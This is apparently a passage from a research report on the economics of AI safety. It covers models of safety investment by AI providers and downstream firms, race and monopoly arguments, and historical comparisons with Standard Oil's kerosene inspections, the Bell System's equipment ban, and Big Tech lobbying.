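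A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the provider's safety data, k is the firm's own, and b is the cost of accidents that more data could prevent. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's general data fits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data does. The provider's data helps every firm, while a firm's own data helps only that firm.

Tsoy compares the outcome with two benchmarks. One is the investment that would maximize the combined profit of the provider and all the firms. The other, market welfare, also counts the benefit consumers get from the products, but not the harm accidents do to them.

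Downstream firms invest more in safety than would maximize industry profit, because part of what a firm gains from a safer product is business taken from competitors, which adds nothing to the industry's total profit. Tsoy's formulas imply that when five firms sell close substitutes (a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), a firm gains 3.7 times as much from lowering its own accident costs as the industry does. These five firms also invest more than would maximize market welfare, which two firms never do, however similar their products.

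The provider tends to invest too little in safety data because it bears the whole cost but keeps only part of the benefit after bargaining. Suppose it has equal bargaining power with the firms, charges by subscription, and has a ρ of one half. It then collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms are also adding their own. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid for more, but each one bargains separately. The shortfall is smaller under subscriptions than under fees per unit of text, because per-unit fees discourage the firms from using the model.

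Tsoy then works out what a regulator could change, assuming perfect enforcement.

| Intervention | Effect on safety investment | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for the firms' products | None if the firms already exceed it. Above that, the firms or the provider add data | Lower profits, and firms may give up using AI |
| Audit that requires a minimum from the provider | The provider adds data and the firms cut back. The total rises only if the minimum exceeds what the firms would have reached anyway | The provider may leave the market if the rule is too strict |
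| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits |
| Subsidy for safety data | Rises if the money goes to the firms while they still add data, or to the provider once they have stopped | Needs public money |
| Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider | None, because the provider raises its fees to match | Higher fees for the firms |

The audit is useful even when the total stays the same. One provider can supply all the firms, so a moderate requirement cuts duplicated work and raises both industry profit and market welfare. If the law creates new liability for the provider instead of moving existing liability, safety investment rises when data can prevent most accidents. Otherwise it can fall, because unavoidable costs shrink the business that pays for precautions.

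Tsoy's model mostly assumes a single provider, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete. In an appendix, Tsoy argues that this difference matters less than it seems. If switching providers is hard enough that they can still make a profit, competition lowers their fees but doesn't change how much they invest in safety. If switching were effortless, they would cut prices until none of them made a profit.

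Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the results should not be applied to them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It argues that fierce competition should produce considerable safety investment for many types of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality, but that frontier labs neglect the forward-looking research needed to prevent catastrophes. Competition may therefore lead a lab to make its chatbot more reliable, as Tsoy predicts, while also pushing it to train its next model too soon.

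### What the International AI Safety Report found

The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than a hundred experts contributed, lists market failure as one of four obstacles to managing AI risk. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and many AI harms fall on people who never bought the product. The report gives the example of fake intimate images, which harm the victims but not the developer.

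They write that firms investing heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against faster competitors. A company that delays a release for more testing could lose market share to a less careful rival. They see a similar pressure between countries that treat AI as strategically important.

The report by Bengio and colleagues is good evidence of what experts believe but weak evidence of what labs do. The works it cites for its claim about firms include race models, an essay on extreme risks by Bengio and others, a paper on cooperation between developers and an analysis of companies' incentives. None of these measures how a lab changed its precautions when a rival pulled ahead. On rivalry between countries, Bengio and colleagues cite *Racing to the Precipice*, so their report isn't independent support for that model. They also note that there is little evidence on whether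 voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

### Could a dominant firm afford to be careful?

If rivalry makes labs hurry, a firm with no close rival might have the time and money to be careful. Each of the models gives this idea some support. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader is safer when its lead is larger. Tsoy finds that stronger competition can lower total safety investment by reducing the profits that pay for it. In Li Gan's model, a single lab would choose the same slow pace as three labs under a common rule.

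The claim holds only if the firm's lead is large and secure. In *Racing to the Precipice*, if the leader would lose everything when a rival wins, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 20 percent. A monopolist that expects a new competitor within a year is still in a race. The claim also requires that trailing labs stay careful or fall so far behind that their carelessness does little harm. The experiment on falling behind suggests that trailing labs may take more risks.

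A monopoly also needs spare profit to spend on safety. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, and no lab today has a large enough lead to raise prices freely. A future monopolist might well have the money, but its owners would still ignore any harm beyond the firm's value, and its customers could not switch to a competitor after an ordinary accident. Tsoy's downstream firms are careful largely because their customers can leave. A monopoly could therefore be safer against catastrophes but less reliable day to day.

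### Do today's valuations assume a monopoly?

The opposite claim is that firms race because they hope to become that dominant firm. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, wrote in a July 2026 Bloomberg column that the labs' valuations "only make sense if one of them ends up a monopoly" (republished by ThePrint as *AI is power-hungry in that other way*, 2026). He added that no company is monopolizing AI yet, and that without a monopoly the labs could compete more intensely for power, with each other and with governments.

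Mukunda gave no figures, and the claim is too strong if taken literally. To justify its first-day value, Anthropic would need to earn about $83 billion a year within five years. The same method gives about $59 billion for OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Earning the combined $142 billion at a 30 percent profit margin would take about $475 billion of revenue, four times what the two companies bring in now. Two firms could share that revenue, just as Apple and Google have both earned enormous profits from smartphones for years. But a 30 percent margin is far above today's, so investors are assuming that a few firms will be able to keep prices up, which is a weaker assumption than that one firm will win everything.

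A lab's share price doesn't show how much it would lose by being late, because the price is an average over possible futures. If three labs are each worth $1.5 trillion, investors might expect each to keep a steady third of the market. Or they might expect one lab to end up worth $4.5 trillion and the other two nothing, without knowing which. The prices are the same in both cases, but the incentives are very different. A lab that arrives a month late loses a month of profit in the steady market, but could lose all its value in the winner-take-all market.

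In Li Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises with the size of the winner's prize. It is 49 percent if the prize is a quarter of the labs' combined value, 75 percent if it is half, and 81 percent if it is three quarters. In the last case, the labs also put every chip they can into research.

A large prize gives firms a reason to hurry only if arriving early helps them win it, and the evidence that it does is mixed. OpenAI had the first hugely popular chatbot and still leads among consumers, but that early lead did not carry over to businesses, where Anthropic reportedly leads. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a head start could become much harder to reverse, and the past few years would be a poor guide.

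OpenAI's planned listing in 2027 will allow a rough test of whether investors expect a single winner. If they do, a strong release by Anthropic should push OpenAI's shares down, and vice versa. If they instead expect the labs to share a growing market, the two stocks should often rise together on such news. The test is imperfect because investors also learn something from any lab's strong model about how fast AI as a whole is improving.

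## What did Standard Oil and the Bell System do with their size?

No AI lab today has a large enough lead to stop worrying about rivals, but Standard Oil and the Bell System once did. By 1880 Standard Oil refined about nine-tenths of US oil. By the early 1930s the Bell System, AT&T's group of telephone companies, ran about four-fifths of US telephones. Each was worth a little under 2 percent of US yearly output shortly before its breakup, and each had money to spare for both safety and politics. Two companies are too few to settle a general question, but their histories are long and well documented.

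### Standard Oil: railroads and politicians

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Cleveland in 1870, and the company grew by shipping its oil more cheaply than competitors could. Railroads privately gave favoured customers rebates on their published freight rates. Around 1870 the listed rate for bringing a barrel of crude to Cleveland and sending the refined oil on to New York was $2.40, and Rockefeller's firm paid $1.65. In exchange it promised sixty carloads a day, which let the railroad run full oil trains with far fewer cars, so part of the discount reflected real savings. Drawbacks are harder to defend, because they were payments that Standard received in some years on oil its competitors shipped, as Crane (2012) describes in *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*

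Economists still argue about who was in charge of this arrangement. *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* (Granitz and Klein, 1996) describes Standard as the enforcer of a railroad cartel. Standard moved its shipments between railroads so that each kept its agreed share of the traffic, and the railroads helped it buy up other refineries. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* attributes the most notorious rebate scheme, the South Improvement Company, to the president of the Pennsylvania Railroad. It also rejects the old charge that Standard sold below cost to bankrupt its rivals.

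There is better evidence that Standard charged high prices wherever it had no rival. Lloyd's *Wealth Against Commonwealth* (1894), a hostile book that relies heavily on sworn testimony, describes a Standard salesman in Boston who had been getting up to 20 cents a gallon for kerosene. When a small refiner from Buffalo arrived, the salesman cut his price to 8 cents, under orders not to sell at a loss.

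State legislatures passed the laws that mattered most to Standard, and at that time they also chose US senators. In 1884 Ohio's legislature sent Henry Payne, the father of Standard's treasurer, to the Senate. Oil producers alleged bribery, but a Senate committee refused a full investigation, according to The Observatory's *The Standard Oil Company and Politics*, a chapter from the journalist Ida Tarbell's history of the company. Tarbell also writes that the Billingsley Bill, a Pennsylvania measure against Standard, failed amid charges that the company had used money to defeat it.

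At the national level, companies could give presidential campaigns as much as they liked. Mark Hanna, who managed William McKinley's 1896 campaign, raised money from businesses that feared McKinley's opponent, William Jennings Bryan, who wanted to add silver to the gold-backed currency. Teaching Cleveland, a local history site, estimates that Hanna raised $3.5 million to $10 million and says that Rockefeller reportedly gave $250,000, which would be 2.5 to 7 percent of the total. McKinley's administration brought only three antitrust suits, none against Standard. But the previous administration had brought only eight, so Rockefeller's gift may not have affected enforcement.

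In 1904 a reporter wrote of seeing a $100,000 check from Standard Oil to Theodore Roosevelt's campaign, according to EBSCO's *Theodore Roosevelt Is Accused of Accepting Corporate Funds*. Roosevelt was embarrassed and told his campaign manager to return the money. Two years later his administration sued to break up the company.

The scandal over company gifts in 1904 led to the Tillman Act of 1907, which the First Amendment Encyclopedia calls the first federal effort to regulate campaign finance. The law barred corporations from spending their own funds on federal elections, but it didn't cover state politics or stop rich owners from giving personally. Corrado's *Money and Politics* notes that the ban on corporate gifts to federal candidates remains in force, though later developments have weakened it.

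In September 1908, the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst began reading out letters that showed the public how Standard dealt with individual politicians. John Archbold, who ran the company day to day, had written them, and two Standard office workers had sold them. Some of the letters had enclosed certificates of deposit for Senator Joseph Foraker of Ohio. Foraker replied that Standard had paid him for legal work unrelated to anything before Congress, as American Heritage's *Hearst's Little Time Bomb* recounts. Hearst also claimed that Archbold had sent Pennsylvania's attorney general £3,000 to kill a bill. The attorney general, who had since become a judge, denied it, according to the Press Association's *Scorching Republicans* (1908).

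The letters are good evidence of the payments, but not of what they bought. Foraker's Senate career ended within months. The Tillman Act would not have stopped the payments to him, because legal fees paid to a senator are not campaign contributions.

Standard's money gave it little protection from prosecution in Washington. When Archbold tried to settle the government's case through a friendly senator, Roosevelt answered that this was a waste of time and that the company should deal directly with the government's lawyers (*Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Jonathan Bourne*, 1908). Standard had more success with the state officials who tested its oil.

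### Standard Oil: exploding kerosene

Kerosene lit most American homes that had no gas or electricity, and it killed thousands of people. Pure kerosene is hard to ignite, and a match dropped into a cup of it goes out. But refining crude oil also produces lighter liquids, such as naphtha and gasoline, which were almost worthless at the time, so many refiners and shopkeepers mixed them into the kerosene. This lowered its flash point, the temperature at which an oil gives off enough vapour to catch fire, and lamps exploded. Bien (2012), in *Lit by Kerosene*, quotes an insurance trade paper's figure of more than 6,000 deaths from kerosene accidents in one year in the 1870s.

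Customers could not see the difference between good and bad oil. In 1891 a Detroit newspaper listed naphtha at about 3 cents a gallon and kerosene at about 9. At those prices, a seller who replaced a quarter of each gallon with naphtha saved 1.5 cents, or a sixth of the cost. The seller kept all the saving, but the whole trade lost sales when people became afraid of kerosene. Suppose that explosions in one town cost the trade $1,000 in sales. A refiner with 1 percent of the market would lose $10, while Standard, with 90 percent, would lose $900. A dominant brand therefore had a much stronger reason than a small refiner to sell a consistent product.

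Standard Oil hired chemists, controlled its refining temperatures, and tested and graded what it sold, according to WTOP's *America 250 how refineries brought consistency to fuel* (2026). Even Ida Tarbell, whose father and brother were independent oilmen, praised its local depots. The Observatory's *Cutting to Kill*, a chapter from her history of the company, describes how the company inspected each depot every two or three months and dealt promptly with complaints.

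This incentive is weak when customers have nowhere else to go. In February 1879, soon after Standard had beaten most of its rivals, merchants from across Europe met in Bremen to protest the quality of American oil. Lloyd reports that they singled out Standard's brands. A witness in an American inquiry that year blamed negligence and said it came mostly from a lack of competition, because Standard could keep its customers without selling good oil.

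Several states hired oil inspectors. Iowa's *First Biennial Report of the State Oil Inspector* (1885) describes one such system. The governor appointed the inspector, who had to post a $20,000 bond and could have no stake in the oil business. A deputy warmed at least half a pint of oil in a closed cup and noted the temperature at which its vapour would burn. If that was below 100°F, he marked the barrel as rejected for lighting. Otherwise he stencilled it as approved, with the temperature and date.

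The owner of the oil paid the fee, which was 40 cents for a single barrel, 5 cents a barrel in lots of more than a hundred, and $4 for a railroad tank car. In fourteen months, the inspector, B. W. Blanchard, and his five deputies checked about 8 million gallons for about $8,800, or a tenth of a cent per gallon. They found only 249 illegal barrels. Blanchard, who was judging his own work, reported that legal kerosene had killed no one in Iowa during that time. He also reported that the big refineries had bought copies of Iowa's test cup and were checking their oil before they shipped it. If so, a cheap test had changed what companies did hundreds of miles away.

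The system's weakness was that the inspectors depended on the companies. Most of Iowa's oil arrived at tank depots, nearly all of them owned by Standard, which probably paid the most in fees. Testing a barrel took half an hour, so the deputies mixed samples from many barrels and tested the mixture. When a depot did not have enough empty barrels to hold a whole tank, the deputy sometimes left his stencil behind so the company's staff could mark the rest. The state Board of Health forbade this, but Blanchard defended it and asked the legislature to make it legal.

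Lloyd says the practice was soon out of control. In 1890 an Iowa deputy complained in writing that inspectors routinely let Standard's companies put the official brand on any oil they liked. The state removed him. The next year a committee of the Minnesota Senate found that oil companies were paying the state's inspectors and using their stencils without supervision. One inspector told the committee, "The Standard Oil Company paid me." In Omaha a newspaper reporter got into a Standard warehouse and saw empty barrels that already carried the stamp of approval.

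Lloyd was campaigning against the trusts, and many of his stories came from newspapers on the same side. But the claim about stencils is credible, because Blanchard had described the practice five years earlier while defending it. The inspectors did not always give way. In *Willis v. Standard Oil Co.* (1892), the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the case of an inspector who had tested 15,260 barrels of Standard's oil without its consent and sued for his fees. The lower court had ruled in his favour.

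Changing the test was an easier way to sell worse oil legally. In July 1891 Michigan replaced its closed cup with an open one. Vapour escapes from an open cup, so the same oil has to get hotter before it flashes, which makes it appear safer than it would be in a lamp. Lamp and stove explosions in Michigan rose from 21, with two deaths, in the first half of 1891 to 80, with nine deaths, in the second half. A trade journal blamed the new law on "the machinations of the Standard Oil Trust" and a weak legislature.

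The season does not explain the increase, because the two halves of a year have almost the same number of dark hours. Newspapers may have reported more accidents once the law was in dispute, but that would explain a fourfold rise only if they had missed most of the earlier ones. The evidence that Standard was behind the change is weaker, because it is mainly accusations in the press.

Some accusations against Standard were misleading. Lloyd wrote that Britain let in dangerous American oil in 1879 by lowering its required flash point from 100°F to 73°F. But the old figure was measured in an open cup and the new one in a closed cup, and British officials meant the two to be equivalent. Lloyd's comparison of London and Glasgow is more useful. Kerosene caused about 19 percent of fires in London, where people burned cheap American oil, and under 2 percent in Glasgow, where most people burned Scottish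 oil that met a stricter standard. Other differences between the cities may have contributed. Experts said that making the American oil safe would cost only a farthing (a quarter of a penny) a gallon.

*Light and Fire*, a history dissertation (Jang 2026), finds that Standard Oil adapted its product to the rules in each market. It sent about 70 percent of its output abroad, where it worked with Britain's inspection system and made its exports safer. In the United States, where standards were patchy, it sold substandard kerosene at premium prices under labels such as "double-refined".

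Standard had even less reason to protect people who were not its customers. In June 1892 a flood on Oil Creek in Pennsylvania undermined a tank that held 15,000 barrels of naphtha. The naphtha spread over the water and caught fire, and a coroner's jury in Oil City held an inquest on 55 bodies at one sitting. According to Lloyd, the tank belonged to one of Standard's subsidiaries, stood on sand beside the creek without protection, and had already drawn complaints. It had been there for about four years, although Standard inspected its depots every few months. The jury found the owners guilty of gross carelessness.

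### Standard Oil: how the state acted

State courts acted first. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled against the Standard Oil Trust in 1892, and the trust formally dissolved, but the same men kept running the companies together. In 1899 they put the companies under one New Jersey company.

In a case brought by the federal government, a judge fined Standard $29 million in 1907 for accepting illegal rebates, but an appeals court threw out the fine the next year. Roosevelt thought the fine excessive but would have preferred to reduce it rather than throw it out. He also agreed with his attorney general that Archbold must have known about the ruling in advance (*Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Charles J. Bonaparte*, 1908).

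The government won the other case, which it had filed in 1906 under the Sherman Antitrust Act. In *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. U.S.* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld an order to break up the company. The government had focused on the railroad rebates and how they forced rival refiners to sell out. Klein (2012), in *The "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, says the government aimed largely to protect competitors rather than competition, a goal he calls discredited. Jang argues that anger over unsafe oil also helped turn the public against the company.

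The order gave the New Jersey company six months to distribute its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. The same people therefore owned the parent and all 33 former subsidiaries, and these 34 companies were slow to compete with each other.

In *The Prize* (1990), a history of the oil industry, Daniel Yergin reports that most of the successor companies' shares doubled in value within a year of the breakup and that those of Standard Oil of Indiana tripled. Cars were increasing the demand for gasoline, and investors could now see separate accounts for businesses whose finances Standard had kept secret. Rockefeller, who owned about a quarter of the company, became much richer.

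Breaking up Standard, the harshest penalty in antitrust law, cost its owners nothing in the end. This weakens the franchise value argument, which relies on owners fearing that the government will destroy a valuable firm. The government could still scare owners by closing a company or cancelling its licence, but it did neither to Standard.

The order also did not address the quality of the oil. Michigan's current rule, a closed-cup test at 100°F, comes from a 1931 law, passed when most American homes already had electric light.

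### The Bell System: political influence

Theodore Vail, AT&T's president from 1907, took a different approach to government. A document from the FCC, the federal telephone regulator, describes his strategy as consolidation and regulation. AT&T bought independent telephone companies, which together had about half the country's telephones, and took control of Western Union, the largest telegraph company. Vail accepted public regulation in exchange for AT&T being the only telephone company.

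The Justice Department responded with an antitrust suit. On December 19, 1913, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the attorney general that AT&T would sell its shares in Western Union, worth about $30 million, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines. The government accepted this offer, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, and dropped the idea of breaking up AT&T.

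President Wilson was pleased that AT&T should "volunteer to adjust the business to the conditions of competition" (*Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, 1913). The financier George Perkins objected to the government splitting up AT&T and Western Union, which he said had together provided better and cheaper services, such as the overnight telegram (*Interview with George Perkins, December 1913*).

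AT&T did sell the shares and open its lines, but the limit on buying competitors lasted only a few years. In his report for 1914, the attorney general interpreted the promise as allowing two competing local exchanges to merge, even if Bell owned one of them. In 1917 a new interpretation let AT&T buy competitors as long as it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents, according to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*. The Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?* dates that swap rule to 1913, but 1917 fits the sequence of events better.

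In 1921 Congress let a federal commission approve telephone mergers and exempt them from antitrust law. By 1934 the commission had approved 271 of the 274 purchases that AT&T proposed, according to Adam Thierer's *Unnatural Monopoly* (1994).

Opening the lines also strengthened AT&T, because an independent company that could send its customers' calls over Bell's long-distance network had little reason to help build a competing one. AT&T ended up with 98% of long distance, according to the headline of Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*.

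The government kept loosening AT&T's promise, so the company had no need to break it. Kingsbury had made the offer to an attorney general who was threatening to sue, but later officials did not want a lawsuit. Many people had also come to think that two telephone systems in one town were a nuisance, since customers of one could not call customers of the other.

The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC and made the bargain permanent. Companies had to charge "just and reasonable" rates for calls between states and publish them, while state commissions set most local rates. Regulators let the company cover its costs and earn a set return on the money it had invested. As a formula,

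allowed revenue = operating costs + r × K,

where K is the value of the company's equipment and buildings and r is the allowed rate of return. Suppose that AT&T spent $1 billion on sturdier equipment and r was 8 percent. It could then collect another $80 million a year on top of its costs. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that whenever r is higher than what it costs the firm to raise money, the firm gains by investing too much. A regulated monopoly therefore had a financial reason to overspend on reliability.

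AT&T's later influence came partly from its large workforce, which was spread across almost every congressional district. In 1976 the company promoted a bill that would have protected its long-distance monopoly from new competitors. Well over a hundred members of Congress sponsored it, but it never passed.

The armed forces also depended on AT&T. It built missile defence systems and managed Sandia, a laboratory that designed parts of nuclear weapons. When the Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, the Defense Department argued against the split. AT&T had become important enough for one department to defend it against another, which is a form of structural power.

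### The Bell System: service and "harm to the network"

The Bell System generally provided good telephone service. About 40 percent of US households had a telephone in 1930, and more than 90 percent had one by 1970. Calls were reliable, and equipment lasted for decades. Customers paid for this quality through their bills, and they also had to rent their telephones from the company.

AT&T's published terms banned customers from attaching any device that the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T defended the ban on safety grounds, arguing that one faulty device could disturb other people's calls or injure a repair worker, so whoever was responsible for the network had to control everything connected to it. For decades this argument also kept other manufacturers out of the market.

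The Hush-A-Phone was a cup with no electrical parts that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece to keep others in the room from hearing the conversation. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948, and in 1955 the commission sided with AT&T on the ground that the cup made voices less clear to the person at the other end. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1956. The judges noted that a caller could get the same effect with a cupped hand, and held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

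The Carterfone was a harder case because it connected a telephone to another communication system. Thomas Carter, a Texan, designed it so that people in oil fields and on ranches could talk by two-way radio to someone on the telephone. The user put the telephone's handset into a cradle, which passed sound between the handset and the radio without an electrical connection to the line. Carter had sold about 3,500 by 1968, when the FCC found that the device did no harm and that AT&T's ban had been unreasonable from the start. AT&T could still set reasonable standards to protect the network, but it could not exclude a device just because someone else had made it.

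AT&T then required customers who wanted to connect other makers' equipment directly to rent a protective device from the telephone company. The dispute continued until the FCC had better evidence of the danger. In 1970 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences reported that, with uncontrolled connections, high voltages could injure workers, strong signals could leak into other people's calls, and bad signalling could upset the switching and billing equipment. But the panel also concluded that a programme of standards and certification could prevent these harms without AT&T's devices.

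The FCC set up a registration programme for telephone equipment in 1975, and it took full effect in 1977 after a court challenge. Manufacturers that had a product tested against published limits and registered it with the FCC could sell it to anyone. Shops were soon selling answering machines, cheap telephones and modems.

The danger AT&T described was real, but its ban on equipment made by others was much broader than the danger required. The FCC's rules protected the network just as well by limiting what any equipment could do to the line, regardless of who made it. A workable standard came more than twenty years after the first complaint, and for most of that time AT&T was the main source of expertise on the hazards of its own network.

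### The Bell System: how the state acted

The 1949 lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a settlement, known as a consent decree. AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to limit its business to regulated communications and government work. It also had to license all its existing patents to American companies without charge, including those on the transistor, which its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented in 1947.

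*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), by Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer, measured the effect of the free licences. The decree covered 7,820 patents, a little over 1 percent of all US patents then in force. The study compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited other owners' patents from the same year and technical field that had received as many citations before the lawsuit.

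After the decree, citations of Bell's patents rose by about 17 percent relative to the comparison group, with young and small companies accounting for most of the rise. But the study found no effect in telephone equipment, where the decree had left Bell's monopoly in place. Western Electric was still the Bell companies' main supplier and AT&T still banned outside devices, so inventors could use Bell's telephone patents for free but had almost nobody to sell the results to.

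The Justice Department sued again in 1974. The trial began in 1981, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the department to drop the case because the armed forces relied on a single national network. William Baxter, who ran the antitrust division, refused, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to break itself up. On January 1, 1984, it gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven regional ones. AT&T kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and the government lifted the 1956 limits on its other business. Shareholders received one share in each regional company for every ten AT&T shares, so they again kept their ownership of all the parts.

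### How far the comparison with AI firms goes

Standard Oil and the Bell System were very profitable when investors valued them so highly. Around 1892 the Standard Oil Trust was worth $166.5 million and paid its owners $10.8 million a year, so its value was about 15 times its dividends. AT&T maintained its $9 dividend throughout the Depression. Either company could have paid for much more safety out of one year's profit. Anthropic made an operating loss in its latest reported quarter, so it has no comparable profit to draw on.

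Both companies were also under little pressure to move quickly. Telephone customers who disliked the pace of improvement could not switch to a competitor, so Bell could spend more than a decade developing its first large electronic exchange, which opened in 1965, and lose almost nothing by the delay. Bell's reliability is therefore evidence that a monopoly will pay for quality when regulators let it charge customers for the expense. It is weak evidence about whether an AI lab would postpone a model while a rival was releasing one.

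Kerosene accidents also differed from a potential AI catastrophe. They killed thousands of people a year, but nearly always a few at a time. One of the costliest fires that Bien lists for Michigan in November 1891 did $17,000 of damage, and Standard's yearly dividends would have covered more than 600 fires of that size. Standard could afford to pay damages, but it escaped most of the cost because victims struggled to prove whose oil had been in the lamp. Frequent small accidents also showed quickly whether the rules worked. Within six months of Michigan's change, anyone who counted explosions could see that something had gone wrong. A catastrophic AI accident might happen only once, and it could cost more than the lab is worth.

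The comparison with AI labs holds better for the companies' influence on safety testing. Standard was most successful at influencing the inspectors and the test cup they used, which few voters understood, while its large campaign gifts did not save it in court. AI labs design many of the tests of their own models, and some outside testers depend on the labs for access or payment, much as Iowa's deputies depended on fees from the oil companies. The choice of test matters as much for AI as it did for oil in Michigan. But a deputy with a cup and a thermometer could measure a barrel's flash point in half an hour, and no AI test yet gives such a simple and trustworthy number.

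Bell's argument about harm to the network also resembles the claim that only certain AI companies can safely build or release powerful models. A lab that makes this claim may be right about the danger, but the Carterfone case is a reason to ask whether the proposed rule limits what any model can do or limits who may build one.

The most important difference between these companies and AI firms may be how much time the government had to act. Standard Oil had dominated refining for about 30 years when the Supreme Court broke it up, and 70 years passed between the Kingsbury Commitment and the end of the Bell System. The final lawsuits alone took nearly five years for Standard Oil and more than seven for AT&T. Oil lamps and telephones changed slowly enough for a late remedy to be useful. Anthropic was five years old when it listed at $1.5 trillion. A lawsuit as long as Standard Oil's that ended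 at the listing would have begun before Anthropic had released a product.

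## What has Big Tech's market value meant for its politics and its handling of harm?

Standard Oil and the Bell System did much of their political work out of public view. Since 1996, US law has required companies to report their federal lobbying spending, so the record is fuller for Big Tech, which usually means Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram).

### Microsoft before and after its antitrust case

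In 1995 Microsoft was already one of America's most valuable companies, but it had one lobbyist in Washington, who worked out of a suburban sales office. It reported about $2 million of federal lobbying in 1997. In May 1998 the Justice Department and 20 states sued, accusing Microsoft of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, mainly by suppressing competition from the Netscape web browser. By 2000 its lobbying had passed $6 million a year, and its political donations had risen from a few hundred thousand dollars in the 1996 election cycle to more than $4 million in the 2000 cycle.

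In 1999 the Washington Post reported that Microsoft's lobbyists had urged Congress to cut the budget of the antitrust division that was suing the company. The New York Times reported that Microsoft had secretly paid for newspaper advertisements in which 240 academics criticized antitrust enforcement.

By the end of 1999 Microsoft was worth about $600 billion, or 6 percent of annual US output, a larger share than Anthropic reached on its first day of trading. In April 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled against the company, and its shares fell about 14 percent in a day. In June he ordered it to split in two. A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but threw out the split, partly because Jackson had talked to reporters about the case. The Justice Department, by then under President George W. Bush, stopped seeking a breakup in September 2001 and settled two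 months later.

The settlement let computer makers promote competing software and required Microsoft to tell other developers how to make their programs work with Windows. Most of its terms ran until 2007 and some until 2011. By the time a judge approved it in 2002, Microsoft's browser had about 90% of the market, so it came too late to help Netscape.

It is unclear how much the lobbying contributed to the settlement, because the appeals court had already removed the breakup order and a Republican administration might have settled anyway. But Microsoft never went back to having one lobbyist. In *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (2014), William Kerr, William Lincoln and Prachi Mishra found that US companies generally keep lobbying once they start. A firm that lobbied in one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying in the next, which they attributed to the up-front cost of starting.

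### How much Big Tech lobbies

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. The 2012 and 2018 figures are totals from OpenSecrets, a group that compiles lobbying disclosures. The 2025 figures for Meta, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent) come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg. The 2025 figures for Apple and Microsoft are double their spending in the second half of that year, which Axios reported in *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

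| Company | 2012 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3.9 | 12.6 | 26.3 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 14.4 | 17.9 |
| Alphabet | 18.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 |
| Apple | 2.0 | 6.7 | about 10 |
| Microsoft | 8.1 | 9.5 | about 9 |

Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $7.1 million, compared with $4.4 million for Amazon and $2.9 million for Google, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta again led Big Tech in the third quarter with $5.9 million, almost the same as a year earlier, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

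Market value explains lobbying spending poorly. Alphabet was worth about $0.7 trillion at the end of 2018 and about $3.8 trillion at the end of 2025, yet its lobbying spending fell by 40 percent. Microsoft's has barely changed since 2012, though the company is worth more than ten times as much. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, summarizing a Financial Times report, said Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of 2026, close to their usual levels.

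Political threats explain lobbying spending better than market value does. Apple spent $1.8 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2019, when, as Fortune (2019) reported, both federal antitrust agencies had just begun broad reviews of the industry. Meta's lobbying grew as Congress took up bills on children's online safety, and in late 2025 Meta reported lobbying on those bills, among other subjects.

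These sums are small for companies of this size. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, or about $23 million an hour, so its lobbying budget for the year equaled about 70 minutes of revenue. A firm worth much less than a trillion dollars can also afford this kind of influence.

The disclosures cover only federal lobbying, but companies also lobby state legislatures, fund research groups and pay trade associations. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million in the first quarter of 2026. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, also found that six of the companies had 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet had 88 and Meta 86. By the second quarter, the six companies had 324 lobbyists, according to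 Issue One.

Charity is another channel for political influence. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found that corporate foundations give more to charities in a politician's district when that politician joins a committee that matters to the company. They estimated that about 6 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, an amount equal to 35 percent of what companies spend on federal lobbying.

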